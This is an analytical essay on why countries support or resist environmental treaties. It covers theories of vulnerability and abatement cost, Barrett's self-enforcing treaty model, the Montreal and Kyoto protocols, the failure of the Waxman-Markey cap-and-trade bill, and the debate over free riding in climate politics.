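In *Explaining national climate change policies*, Rowlands (1995) applied the theory to 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He measured vulnerability by the expected effects of climate change on farming and of sea-level rise. He estimated the cost of cutting emissions from earlier studies, each country's future energy needs and its ability to switch fuels. He then predicted whether each country would promote an agreement, resist it or remain passive. He was right about 11 countries, compared with about eight expected from guessing at random among the three positions.

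Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), tested 116 countries on their pledges for the 2015 agreement. Schuster took vulnerability from a University of Notre Dame index and used carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output as a proxy for abatement cost. Countries above a dividing line near the median counted as high on each measure. Each country's actual position depended on how far its pledge exceeded or fell short of a "fair share" of the world's cuts, based partly on its emissions since 1850.

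| Result | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as predicted | 37 | 32% |
| One category away | 42 | 36% |
| Two categories away | 31 | 27% |
| Three categories away | 6 | 5% |

Random guessing would get 25 percent exactly right. Schuster counted predictions that were one category off as rough successes, which raises the predictions' success rate to 68 percent, but with only four categories such near misses are common even by chance. If the same predictions had been assigned to countries at random, about 63 percent would have been within one category.

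Schuster also concluded that most countries were more ambitious than the theory predicted, because the theory predicted 23 pushers and the data showed 29. But the thesis defined pushers as the top quarter of the 116 scores, so there would have been 29 however ambitious the countries were. The scores also didn't measure ambition alone, because they depended on each country's fair share. A rich country that has burned coal since the nineteenth century has such a large fair share that even an expensive pledge can fall short of it, while China, Kazakhstan, Mauritius, South Africa and Thailand, all predicted to be draggers, came out as pushers. Emissions per dollar are an equally doubtful measure of the cost of cutting emissions, because an economy that wastes a lot of coal may have cheap ways to cut back. The thesis is therefore weak evidence either for or against the theory.

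Tubi, Fischhendler and Feitelson (2012) looked at vulnerability by itself in *The effect of vulnerability on climate change mitigation policies*. They compared more than 90 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found that the damage a country could expect from climate change had no effect on its policies for cutting emissions. Countries that were better able to adapt declared stronger policies, but their ability to adapt had no significant effect on the policies they put into practice. Tubi and colleagues attributed the missing effect of expected damage to the uncertainty of the estimates, which weakens a government's reason to act.

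Most developing countries were sceptical of early climate action, but small island states pressed for it because they had good reason to fear rising seas and storms. The theory has also had some success in linking countries' positions to the costs they face. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, observes that the countries most credibly willing to act include many that produce little fossil fuel, such as much of Europe and the islands of the Pacific and Caribbean. It adds that even these countries disagree about how and when to act, which the four categories were not designed to predict.

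### Would the United States have acted alone on ozone?

Which countries push for a treaty also varies from one environmental problem to the next. According to Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the United States was an early supporter of ozone controls but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant to support ozone controls but active on climate. Differences in how much the two countries value environmental protection in general can't explain both pairs of positions.

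Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explained the American half of this pattern by what each treaty offered the United States. A 1988 US government analysis estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over several generations. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion.

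The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries. By the estimates Sunstein used, it would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. Acting alone would have cost the country as much and brought almost no benefit. Sunstein noted that because greenhouse gases accumulate, the problem would not have shrunk very much even if the United States and China had both stopped emitting completely.

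By the 1988 figures, the United States made the group privileged in Olson's sense, because acting alone would have returned more than sixty times its cost. The estimate depends on long-range forecasts and on the dollar value given to a life, and it would be lower if CFC production had moved abroad. But acting alone would have been a loss only if these problems removed more than 98 percent of the estimated benefit.

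This does not mean the United States would have acted alone. The Reagan administration had let a domestic proposal lapse a few years earlier. The 1988 analysis appeared after the United States had signed the treaty, so it cannot by itself have persuaded the government to negotiate. Olson's argument depends on a member being able to act on its own interest, but the country that stood to gain $1.4 trillion was made up of people with small individual stakes and companies with large ones.

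Like DuPont, the U.S. government had reason to prefer a worldwide rule to a national one. Cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States and cost it nothing, and the American delegation worked hard to obtain them. The figures therefore explain both why the United States was willing to go first and why it wanted a treaty.

The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein had played down the differences between ozone and climate, and that cost-benefit analysis was not a reliable method. The second objection matters more for judging what governments should have done than for explaining what they did. If American officials believed that Kyoto would cost 27 times what it returned, the belief could have influenced them even if it was wrong. But showing that it did would require evidence that they accepted the estimate and used it, and its publication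 shows only that it was available to them.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental treaties would last, given that no government can force another to stay in one. A treaty lasts only if each member is better off staying than leaving.

Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of $10 million, and each country's cut is worth $3 million to every country, including itself. A country acting alone would lose $7 million. Three acting together would each receive $9 million in benefits, a net loss of $1 million, but four would each receive $12 million, a net gain of $2 million. The smallest group that can profit by acting is therefore four countries, and this minimum size is the k that Hardin used for lobbies.

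A treaty with four members can last because if one leaves, the other three no longer gain by cutting, so they stop, and the leaver loses its $2 million gain. In a treaty with five members, each gains $5 million, but a country that leaves receives $12 million from the cuts of the remaining four, who still gain by continuing. Countries will therefore keep leaving a larger treaty until only four remain.

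If one country's cut is worth only $110,000 to each country, 91 countries must act together to break even, so the treaty will have 91 members. The table compares the two cases.

| Value of one country's cut to each country | Members of a lasting treaty | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 4 | $1.16 billion | $29 billion |
| $110,000 | 91 | $91 million | $100 million |

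The treaty with nearly universal membership captures almost all the possible gains from cooperation, but those gains are small. The treaty with $29 billion in possible gains captures 4 percent of them. Finus (2004) explains in a survey of treaty theory that larger benefits relative to costs call for more abatement by the world as a whole. Barrett argues that larger benefits also make it easier for a few countries to abate without the others, and more tempting for the rest to let them.

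All 100 countries would also cut their pollution, without any treaty, if each country's own cut were worth $11 million to it. They might sign a treaty anyway, and it would appear very successful. Barrett reached the same conclusion in his full model, where countries choose how much to cut and not just whether to. If a treaty relies only on the threat that members will relax their own efforts, it attracts many members when it adds little to what they would do separately.

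Trade restrictions add a penalty that falls only on outsiders. In the example with a value of $3 million, a country that stays out of an established treaty saves $10 million and gives up $3 million, so it is $7 million ahead. Suppose members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, and an outsider loses $200,000 for every member it can no longer trade with. With four members, an outsider loses only $800,000, which is too little to make it join. With 36 members, it loses $7.2 million, so every remaining country does better to join. Each new member raises the penalty for the countries still outside, until all 100 have joined.

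The difficulty is then getting the first 36 countries to join. With 20 members, the penalty is too small to hold them, and the treaty shrinks back to four. The residents of the poor district face the same problem, since each would call city hall only if 40 neighbours had already done so. Governments can solve it by agreeing that nobody is bound until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, for example, required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals.

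The penalty also has to be believable. The restrictions on trade in CFCs were believable because they protected the members' own producers. Evidence that such a threat works is hard to find because, if it succeeds, countries join and nobody has to carry it out. The trade statistics would then look much the same as if the threat had made no difference.

### Whether the Montreal Protocol only recorded voluntary cuts

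If Barrett is right, the Montreal Protocol, the most admired environmental treaty, may have done very little. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested this in 1997 with data on CFC emissions in 61 countries in the late 1980s. The original protocol began with a freeze in mid-1989 and required no reductions until 1993, so they treated earlier cuts as voluntary contributions to a collective good. They then tested whether each country had cut emissions only as much as suited its own interests, given what the others were doing. The cuts fit this pattern, with richer countries doing more, and Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the protocol may have been more symbolic than a real instance of cooperation.

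Countries that cut CFCs before the treaty required it may still have done so because of the treaty. A refrigerator maker that expects CFCs to become scarce in 1993 has reason to redesign its products in 1988, and a government that has just signed has reason to encourage the change. To tell whether the treaty caused the early cuts, a researcher would need to know what the same countries would have done if the Montreal talks had failed.

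Country size is another difficulty, because large economies used more CFCs and so had more to cut, whatever their motive. In a 2009 article, the economist Ulrich Wagner disputed whether the data showed that the cuts were voluntary. Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the 1980s, their data end before the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely, pay poorer countries to switch and apply the trade measures. Rich countries might well have halved their consumption without a treaty, but it is much harder to see why India or China would have given up a cheap refrigerant without one.

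Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's later work treats signing a treaty and cutting pollution as separate decisions. They expected pushers that signed would comply fully or do more than the treaty required. Pushers that refused to sign, perhaps because their voters thought the treaty too weak, would still do much of what it required because they wanted the cleaner environment anyway. Draggers that signed, perhaps to get money from other countries or to influence the next round of talks, would comply poorly or not at all. If these expectations are right, the number of signatures is a poor measure of what a treaty has achieved. Total compliance is also a poor measure, because pushers would have done much of the work without the treaty. Pollution cuts by draggers after they join are more informative about the treaty's effect. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta did not test these expectations.

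### Treating states as single actors

All of these models assume that each country has one set of interests. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* objects that governments decide at home whether to ratify treaties, under pressure from domestic interests, institutions and national debates. In Britain, for example, which refused to sign the sulphur protocol, a ministry and the prime minister read the same national interest differently. Measures of Britain's vulnerability and costs cannot capture that disagreement.

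The two-variable theory accounts for lobbying only through the national totals. Falkner argues that, apart from lobbying, companies influenced the ozone treaty through what he calls technological power. Governments setting a date for the end of CFCs had to know whether refrigerators and foam could be made without them by then, and they relied largely on chemical producers and the industries that used their products for the answer. In such cases, estimates of abatement cost depend partly on claims by interested parties. A firm that wants a weak rule can say that substitutes are ten years away, and its government may believe this and negotiate as a dragger.

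The theory also omits norms and the convictions of individual politicians. In 1997 Yasuko Kawashima published an interview study of the carbon dioxide targets of five industrialised countries. Interviewees in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan were concerned about the effects of climate change, while those in the United States stressed the cost of cutting emissions, as the theory would suggest. But political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had also pressed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the expense. Pressure from the rest of the European Union influenced Britain, and Japan wanted an active international role.

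Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that they had aimed for a first approximation, and that anyone who adds a factor should show that it substantially improves the predictions. They also argued that international institutions and worldwide norms are poor explanations for differences between countries, since all countries are exposed to them. This is a fair reply to theories that rely only on such forces, but less so to Kawashima, whose explanation included leaders and regional pressures that differed between countries.

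Other critics wanted to simplify the theory further by using abatement cost alone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that a country with nothing to fear from pollution would then have no reason to accept any cost. They cited Finland, which was willing to pay for pollution control in neighbouring regions of Russia because the damage reached Finnish territory. Such payments can also turn a dragger into a willing member. They work best when the sum is small relative to the giver's wealth and large relative to the recipient's.

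The most serious weakness is that researchers often measure interests after the fact. The sulphur test used maps from 1991 to explain decisions taken in 1985, and nobody knew the cost of replacing CFCs until firms had replaced them. Allowing for governments' perceptions makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If a supposed dragger votes for strict limits, an analyst can always conclude that its government had come to see the danger as greater or the cost as smaller. A fair test would use estimates published before the negotiations began, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tried to do for ozone, and would count West Germany as a wrong prediction.

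Even accurate national figures don't show how costs are distributed within a country. Two countries may each face an abatement cost of half a percent of national income, one through slightly higher electricity bills for everyone and the other through mine closures in a few districts. Both belong in the same row of the table, but the second government will have a harder time getting a treaty ratified, especially if the mining districts hold enough seats in the legislature to block it.

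## Climate policy from Kyoto to the failed US cap-and-trade bill, 1992 to 2010

In 1992 the United States joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set industrialised countries a non-binding aim of holding their greenhouse gas emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. In 2010 the Senate gave up on the only national limit on those emissions that either house of Congress had passed.

Most of the theories would have predicted this outcome, so the failure alone does little to show which of them is right. Olson's and Stigler's arguments pointed to failure at home, and Barrett's model to a small or weak treaty. It is more useful to ask which proposals got furthest, who opposed them and what their sponsors had to give away.

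### Four instruments in Wilson's table

Climate policy has no single place in Wilson's table, because governments can cut emissions in ways that distribute the costs very differently.

Economists usually recommend a carbon tax on the whole economy. Eichengreen (2021), in *Logic of Effective Climate Action*, applies Olson's argument to such a tax and concludes that those who bear a disproportionate share of the cost will mobilise against it unless they get a reason not to. Burning a ton of coal releases roughly two tons of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $20 per ton of the gas adds about $40 to the cost of using that coal, which is more than many American mines charged for the coal itself around 2009. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* explains that the losses are greatest for firms whose mines, refineries or power stations would lose much of their value.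 Ordinary households pay too. Legal Planet's *On carbon pricing and mass climate movements* (2024) argues that economists like a carbon price partly because it makes the cost obvious to everyone, and that this visibility also makes it a poor policy to start with.

Limits on emissions from power plants put most of the direct cost on the companies that own coal plants. Customers may pay slightly more, but their bills do not show why. The limits fit Wilson's entrepreneurial cell unless companies that sell gas, wind or nuclear power organise to support them, in which case the contest becomes interest-group politics.

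Under a tradable permit system, the government caps total emissions and issues a permit for each ton, which companies can buy and sell. If the government sells all the permits, the effect on companies is much like that of a tax. If it gives them away, some polluters can make money. Suppose a power company sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year in a competitive market, its plants emit one ton per megawatt-hour, and permits trade at $15. Generating a megawatt-hour uses up a permit the company could have sold for $15, so it will generate only if the price of electricity covers that amount. If its competitors are in the same position, the price rises by $15 and the company's revenue rises by $150 million. If the company must buy all its permits, it spends that $150 million on them. If it gets 9 million free, it spends only $15 million and is $135 million better off. Its customers pay $150 million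 more, and taxpayers lose the money the government could have raised by selling the permits.

Subsidies for clean energy are even closer to client politics. Each taxpayer pays a little, while wind and solar companies gain a lot. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment notes that people respond more to visible costs and benefits than to hidden ones, and few voters notice a tax credit. In the Niskanen Center's *When and Where Can Climate Policy Succeed?* (2019), the political scientist Leah Stokes says that tax credits and requirements to buy renewable power first passed with little notice and later proved popular.

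| Instrument | Who pays | Who gains soon | What people notice | Closest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Everyone who buys energy, and coal and oil companies most of all | Households, if the government returns the revenue | Higher prices | Entrepreneurial |
| Limits on power plants | Owners of coal plants, and miners | People downwind, and rival energy companies | Plant closures | Entrepreneurial or interest-group |
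| Free tradable permits | Energy buyers and taxpayers | Companies that receive permits | Higher bills, but not the gift | Client |
| Clean-energy subsidies | Taxpayers | Wind and solar companies | Very little | Client |

This classification suggests that governments will subsidise clean energy more readily than they tax carbon, and that supporters of a cap will have to give permits away. The order of policies may also matter. Legal Planet's *On the future of climate policy* argues that subsidies and regulation create industries with a stake in climate policy, which can then lobby for stricter measures, including carbon prices.

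### Benefits to other countries and later generations

Much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot vote for the politicians who provide it. None of Wilson's cells describes this kind of benefit. In his examples, the people who shared a diffuse benefit could vote for the politician who provided it.

Suppose a law costs Americans $10 billion now and prevents $40 billion of climate damage. If a tenth of that damage would have occurred in the United States, and a quarter of the US damage would have fallen on people who can vote today, those people gain $1 billion. A selfish voter who understood the law would vote against it, whereas each citizen gained $5 from the five-firm rule and would have voted for it if asked. Olson's explanation of why people do not organise or inform themselves therefore does not fully account for the problem.

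Advocates of climate policy have to rely more on concern for other people than Nader did when he talked to drivers about their own cars. Voters do have some of that concern, and burning less coal also cleans the air for people alive now.

Political institutions may affect how often governments accept such a bargain. In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, Finnegan (2019) compared rich democracies and argued that proportional electoral systems make politicians' seats safer, which allows them to impose short-term costs on voters. He also gave weight to established relationships between industry and the state, which, like electoral systems, do not appear in Wilson's table.

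### The Senate's resolution of 1997

The members of the climate convention met in Berlin in 1995 and agreed to negotiate further commitments for industrialised countries but none for developing ones, including China, India, Brazil and Mexico. The following year they agreed to make the new limits legally binding. They planned to finish the treaty in Kyoto in December 1997.

In June 1997 Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a resolution on international climate agreements. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, it declared that the United States should not sign an agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period", or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.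 The Senate approved the resolution on 25 July by 95 votes to 0.

The two conditions are connected. Suppose a limit on emissions adds $50 to the cost of making a ton of steel that sells for $500. If every steelmaker in the world faces the same limit, the price rises to about $550, and millions of people who buy cars and refrigerators share the cost. If foreign steelmakers are exempt and can supply the American market at $500, an American company must absorb the $50 or lose the sale. Exempting foreign producers can therefore turn a diffuse cost at home into a concentrated one that falls on the American industry's workers and owners.

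This helps to explain who supported the resolution. *Seizing the High Ground*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute publication written by opponents of the Kyoto treaty, says that business, labour and agriculture solidly backed the resolution. Employers and unions had opposed each other over the workplace-safety law that Wilson used as an example of interest-group politics. The witnesses listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) include the National Association of Manufacturers, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Nebraska Farm Bureau. At the hearings, Hagel asked why the administration wanted binding limits for the United States but not for nearly 130 other countries, including China, whose emissions he expected to exceed America's soon.

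The concern about foreign competitors was like DuPont's in the 1980s, but the Senate's condition was stricter than the terms the United States had accepted for ozone. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply. A climate treaty that did the same would have had trouble meeting the Senate's requirement that developing countries make commitments for the same compliance period as developed countries.

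The Byrd-Hagel resolution was not binding, and both senators who wanted a stronger climate treaty and senators who wanted none could support it, so the 95 to 0 vote does not show that all 95 opposed a treaty. Byrd said in testimony printed in the Congressional Record that the planned protocol could hurt American industry while failing to address "a looming threat to the global environment". According to a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he hoped the vote would help American negotiators obtain a truly global agreement. Twelve years later, Lieberman cited the resolution to argue against a new agreement in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

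Under the separate condition on economic harm, even a treaty that bound China from the first day could still fail if senators thought the cost to the United States was too high. The resolution set no threshold for that cost. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December without emissions limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

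### The permits in the Waxman-Markey bill

Senators tried several times from 2003 to pass a cap on national emissions. In spring 2009, House Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced the bill that came closest. It would have set up a cap-and-trade system that eventually covered about 85 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions and cut them by 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020 and by 83 percent by 2050.

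The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the net cost of the cap in 2020 at $22 billion, or about $175 per household. The Heritage Foundation predicted that the bill would reduce national output by an average of $393 billion a year between 2012 and 2035. Voters had no easy way to judge between the two figures.

To win support, the sponsors planned to give away most of the permits in the early years. Meng's *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* (2013) puts the free share at 60 percent of all permits over the life of the system. The electricity sector would have received 35 percent of the permits, enough to cover 90 percent of its emissions, according to a fact sheet reproduced in AgWeb's *Waxman Introduces Climate-change Legislation*. Most of these would have gone to local distribution companies, whose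 prices state regulators set. Regulators could make those companies pass the value on to customers, whereas a generating company in a competitive market could keep it, as in the earlier example. The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) also lists coal-fired generators, oil refiners and energy-intensive industries exposed to foreign trade as recipients of free permits.

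Households would have received less of this help than it seemed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare* calculated that more than 60 percent of the relief passing through utilities would go to their business customers. Blonz, Burtraw and Walls's *Climate Policy's Uncertain Outcomes for Households* modelled optimistic and pessimistic outcomes because the effect on families depended on how the complicated scheme worked in practice.

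Investors thought the free permits were valuable. A manufacturing industry qualified for them if it traded heavily with other countries and spent more than 5 percent of the value of its output on energy. Meng (2016), in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*, compared share prices of firms in industries just above and just below the 5 percent line as the bill's prospects changed. He estimated that passage would have raised the value of firms above the line by 7 to 9 percentage points relative to those below it. No such gap appeared in 2007 or 2008, before the rule existed, so the permits are the likely cause.

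The bill therefore combined two kinds of politics. The cap had concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, and the sponsors tried to win support for it by adding benefits for particular industries. The bill had organised supporters as well as opponents, and *Enemy of My Enemy* describes how industries divided over it. BP promoted the bill as a member of a coalition of companies and environmental groups, while Exxon Mobil denied that climate change was a threat. The aluminium company Alcoa had long favoured climate policy, but its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. The National Farmers Union supported the bill, and the American Farm Bureau lobbied against it.

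### The House vote and the Senate

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. Even with the free permits, the bill would have failed if four supporters had changed sides.

The bill's supporters needed 60 of the 100 Senate votes to end debate. In November 2009 the Republican Lindsay Graham joined the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joseph Lieberman in seeking a compromise. In December, governments meeting in Copenhagen failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. President Obama had also chosen to put health care first.

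Graham wanted the bill to allow more offshore oil drilling, which might attract other Republicans. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, causing a spill that released up to 4.9 million barrels of oil. The spill made it harder to offer that concession, whereas Wilson expected dramatic events to help a policy entrepreneur. Graham withdrew three days after the explosion, though he gave a dispute with Democratic leaders over immigration as his reason. The Senate dropped the bill on 22 July.

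### Meng and Rode on the effect of lobbying

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying contributed to this result. According to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all recorded federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. No other policy attracted as much lobbying money between 2000 and 2016.

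American records show how much a company spends on lobbying but usually not whether it wants a bill to pass, and companies' public statements may be misleading. Meng and Rode therefore inferred each company's interest from a betting market and the stock market. On the betting exchange Intrade, people could buy a contract that paid out if the United States enacted a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010, and its price gave an estimate of the odds. Meng and Rode then examined how the share prices of companies that had lobbied moved when those odds changed.

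Suppose the odds of the cap-and-trade bill passing rise by 10 percentage points over two days, and an oil company's shares fall 0.5 percent more than expected from the movement of the rest of the market. The bill would then cost the company about 5 percent of its value if it were certain to pass. A company whose shares rose more than expected would be a winner. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that the expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart, and the winners included General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company.

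Meng and Rode matched these estimates with lobbying records from mid-2009 to the end of 2010. Companies spent more when they stood to gain or lose more. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's institute at the University of Chicago, says that the winners spent more in total than the losers. But spending varied with stakes differently in the two groups. When Meng and Rode interpreted that difference using a game-theoretic model of lobbying, they found that the losers' lobbying was more effective. According to emLab's project page, *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, additional spending had diminishing returns for both groups.

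Meng and Rode estimated that the cap-and-trade bill would have had a 55 percent chance of passing without any lobbying and had a 42 percent chance with it. Earlier research implied that failing to enact the bill would cause $467 billion of climate damage worldwide. They multiplied this by the 13-point difference to get an expected cost of lobbying of about $60 billion in 2018 dollars.

Under this estimate, the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing without any lobbying and a 58 percent chance with it. Lobbying accounts for 13 of those 58 points, a little under a quarter, so the estimate does not mean that lobbying killed the bill.

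The result fits poorly with a simple reading of Olson, since there were few large companies on either side and the side that spent more was less effective. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the companies that stood to lose from the bill might have been better at organising, at gathering information about its consequences or at lobbying on related issues, but their data could not show which. The Senate's rules may also help explain the result, since opponents needed only 41 senators to stop the bill while supporters needed 60.

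These findings depend heavily on a small market. Meng (2013) reports that only 143 people traded the Intrade contract, for a total of $190,000, and that two of them accounted for a large share of the trading. He found no sign that these two had distorted the results, though he could not rule it out. The contract also covered any national cap-and-trade law, not this bill specifically. Finally, nobody observed lobbyists changing senators' minds; the 13 points come from a model of how companies decide what to spend, applied to a single bill.

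*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites research showing that members of Congress who receive large contributions from carbon-emitting firms are more likely to cast votes sceptical of climate policy. This suggests that emitters had influence, but firms may instead give money to politicians who already agree with them.

Meng and Rode suggested giving more of the free permits to companies that would otherwise oppose a bill. Oye and Maxwell had made a similar case for compensating losers in general. The 2009 bill would already have given away permits on a large scale, so the proposal concerns who receives them. Giving permits to a company that would have supported the bill anyway wins no votes. But rewarding opposition also gives every company a reason to threaten to oppose a bill, and Meng and Rode acknowledged that such gifts could be unpopular.

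### Free riding among states

UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* describes governments' free riding on one another's cuts as a common explanation for the lack of climate policy. Sunstein's estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it returned fits this explanation, and so does the Senate's demand in 1997 that developing countries accept limits too. The betting market provides some further evidence, since traders cut the odds of an American climate law by about 7 percentage points when the Copenhagen talks ended without a binding treaty, roughly as much as when Graham withdrew his support.

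Free riding does not explain why the House passed the bill, since no treaty required the United States to cut its emissions and most of the benefits would have gone to other countries. California, the north-eastern states and the European Union also adopted caps. Each emitted less than the United States, so by the same reasoning they had even less to gain from acting alone.

Free riding also does not explain the contest within the United States. If the national interest had clearly been to wait for others, companies would have had little need to spend $700 million on the question, and BP and Exxon Mobil would not have taken opposite sides. Every rich democracy is tempted to free ride, so free riding alone cannot explain the differences among them that Finnegan studied. Political scientists later questioned whether it had been the main obstacle.

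The bill's failure later affected the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country proposes its own emissions cuts. Meng writes that negotiators chose this design partly so that the United States could take part without a binding law from Congress.

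## Climate policy as a contest between winners and losers, 2010 to 2026

Many governments acted on climate change both before and after the 2015 Paris Agreement, which set no penalty for choosing small emissions cuts. If free riding were the main obstacle to climate policy, few should have done much under such an agreement. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, concluded that political scientists had been studying the wrong problem. They argued that whether governments act depends mainly on conflict among domestic groups over who pays, and much less on what other countries do.

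### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions of the free-riding account. The first is that governments will cut emissions when others do and relax when others relax, and the second is that they will do little unless a treaty limits free riding. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, they found weak support for these predictions in many important cases. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. They added that more cautious versions of the free-riding account predict much the same behaviour as explanations based on domestic conflict, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer them.

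Public opinion also fits the first finding. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed citizens of the United States and 25 other countries and found that few wanted their country to cut fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so a government that acts alone and ignores what others do is not evidence against free riding. Suppose avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide is worth $20 to one country and $200 to the world. The country can avoid its first million tons for $5 each, a second million for $15 and a third for $40. It will avoid the first two million whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty, because each ton costs it less than $20. It is still free riding, because it won't avoid the third million, which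 would be worth five times its cost to the world.

In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger maintained that the evidence for free riding was still missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but their defence makes the free-riding account harder to test, because it now fits both governments that act and those that don't.

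Saudi Arabia's behaviour distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. A free rider would welcome other countries' emissions cuts, but Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine a scientific report that supported limiting warming to 1.5°C. Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), call this obstruction, because other countries' cuts would reduce the value of Saudi oil. Oil companies likewise lose sales when their customers use less oil, so they have reason to oppose climate policy everywhere, however many countries take part.

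### Do countries do less when others do more?

Formal models of free riding predict that a country will do less about climate change as the rest of the world does more, if each additional emissions cut is worth less when others have already cut a lot. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this prediction by counting the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024, and found the opposite. After allowing for each country's own trend, a 10 percent rise in the number of laws passed elsewhere was associated with a rise of about 2.7 percentage points in a country's chance of passing one the following year. In an average year, that chance was about one in three.

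Melnick also used American elections to test for free riding. If countries free ride, they should have done more on climate after Donald Trump won in 2016 and less after Joe Biden won in 2020. Other countries' lawmaking showed no statistically significant change after 2016. After 2020, the chance that a country adopted a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points. That estimate uses data from up to four years before and after the election, which include the pandemic and the spending packages that followed it.

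Melnick describes these results as checks on an assumption rather than proof of cause. Countries may act at the same time because solar panels get cheaper for all of them, and passing a law does not necessarily cut emissions. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that free riding is the dominant influence on lawmaking.

Melnick's own explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that spends heavily on clean energy leaves less for the next country to do, which encourages free riding. Its spending also suggests that it expects the investment to pay off. If this makes the next country optimistic enough to accept the risk of an expensive failure, it invests more. Some countries will therefore free ride while others follow the leader.

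Melnick also points out that research on domestic conflict doesn't settle what happens between countries. A coal company may defeat a bill by asking why voters should pay while foreigners don't, as opponents of Kyoto did in 1997. Free riding abroad makes this domestic lobbying more persuasive.

### Assets that climate policy or climate change would destroy

Colgan and colleagues classify people by the assets they own. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, add to warming and lose value when governments restrict emissions. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value as the climate changes. Labour counts as an asset too, so a coal miner whose skills are worth little elsewhere is in a similar position to the mine's owner. Many investors hold both kinds and can sell one to buy the other, but a coal mine always has some owner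 who wants to protect it.

Colgan and colleagues call the contest "existential" when an asset central to someone's life could lose all its value. The Polish town of Bełchatów has 60,000 people. About 8,000 of them work directly for the company that runs its coal mine and power plants, and the town's logo is an "on" button. Residents would treat the closure of the mine very differently from a fall in wages.

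Colgan and colleagues assume that wealth brings political influence, so today's policy affects who will be powerful later. Suppose fossil-fuel owners hold assets worth 100, coastal owners hold assets worth 80, and legislators favour the richer side. With no climate policy, floods cost the coastal owners 5 every decade, and the gap widens as their assets fall to 75 and then 70. But if an unusual election in the first decade produces a law that costs the fossil-fuel owners 30, they end the decade with 70 against the coastal owners' 75, and the coastal owners can then defend the law.

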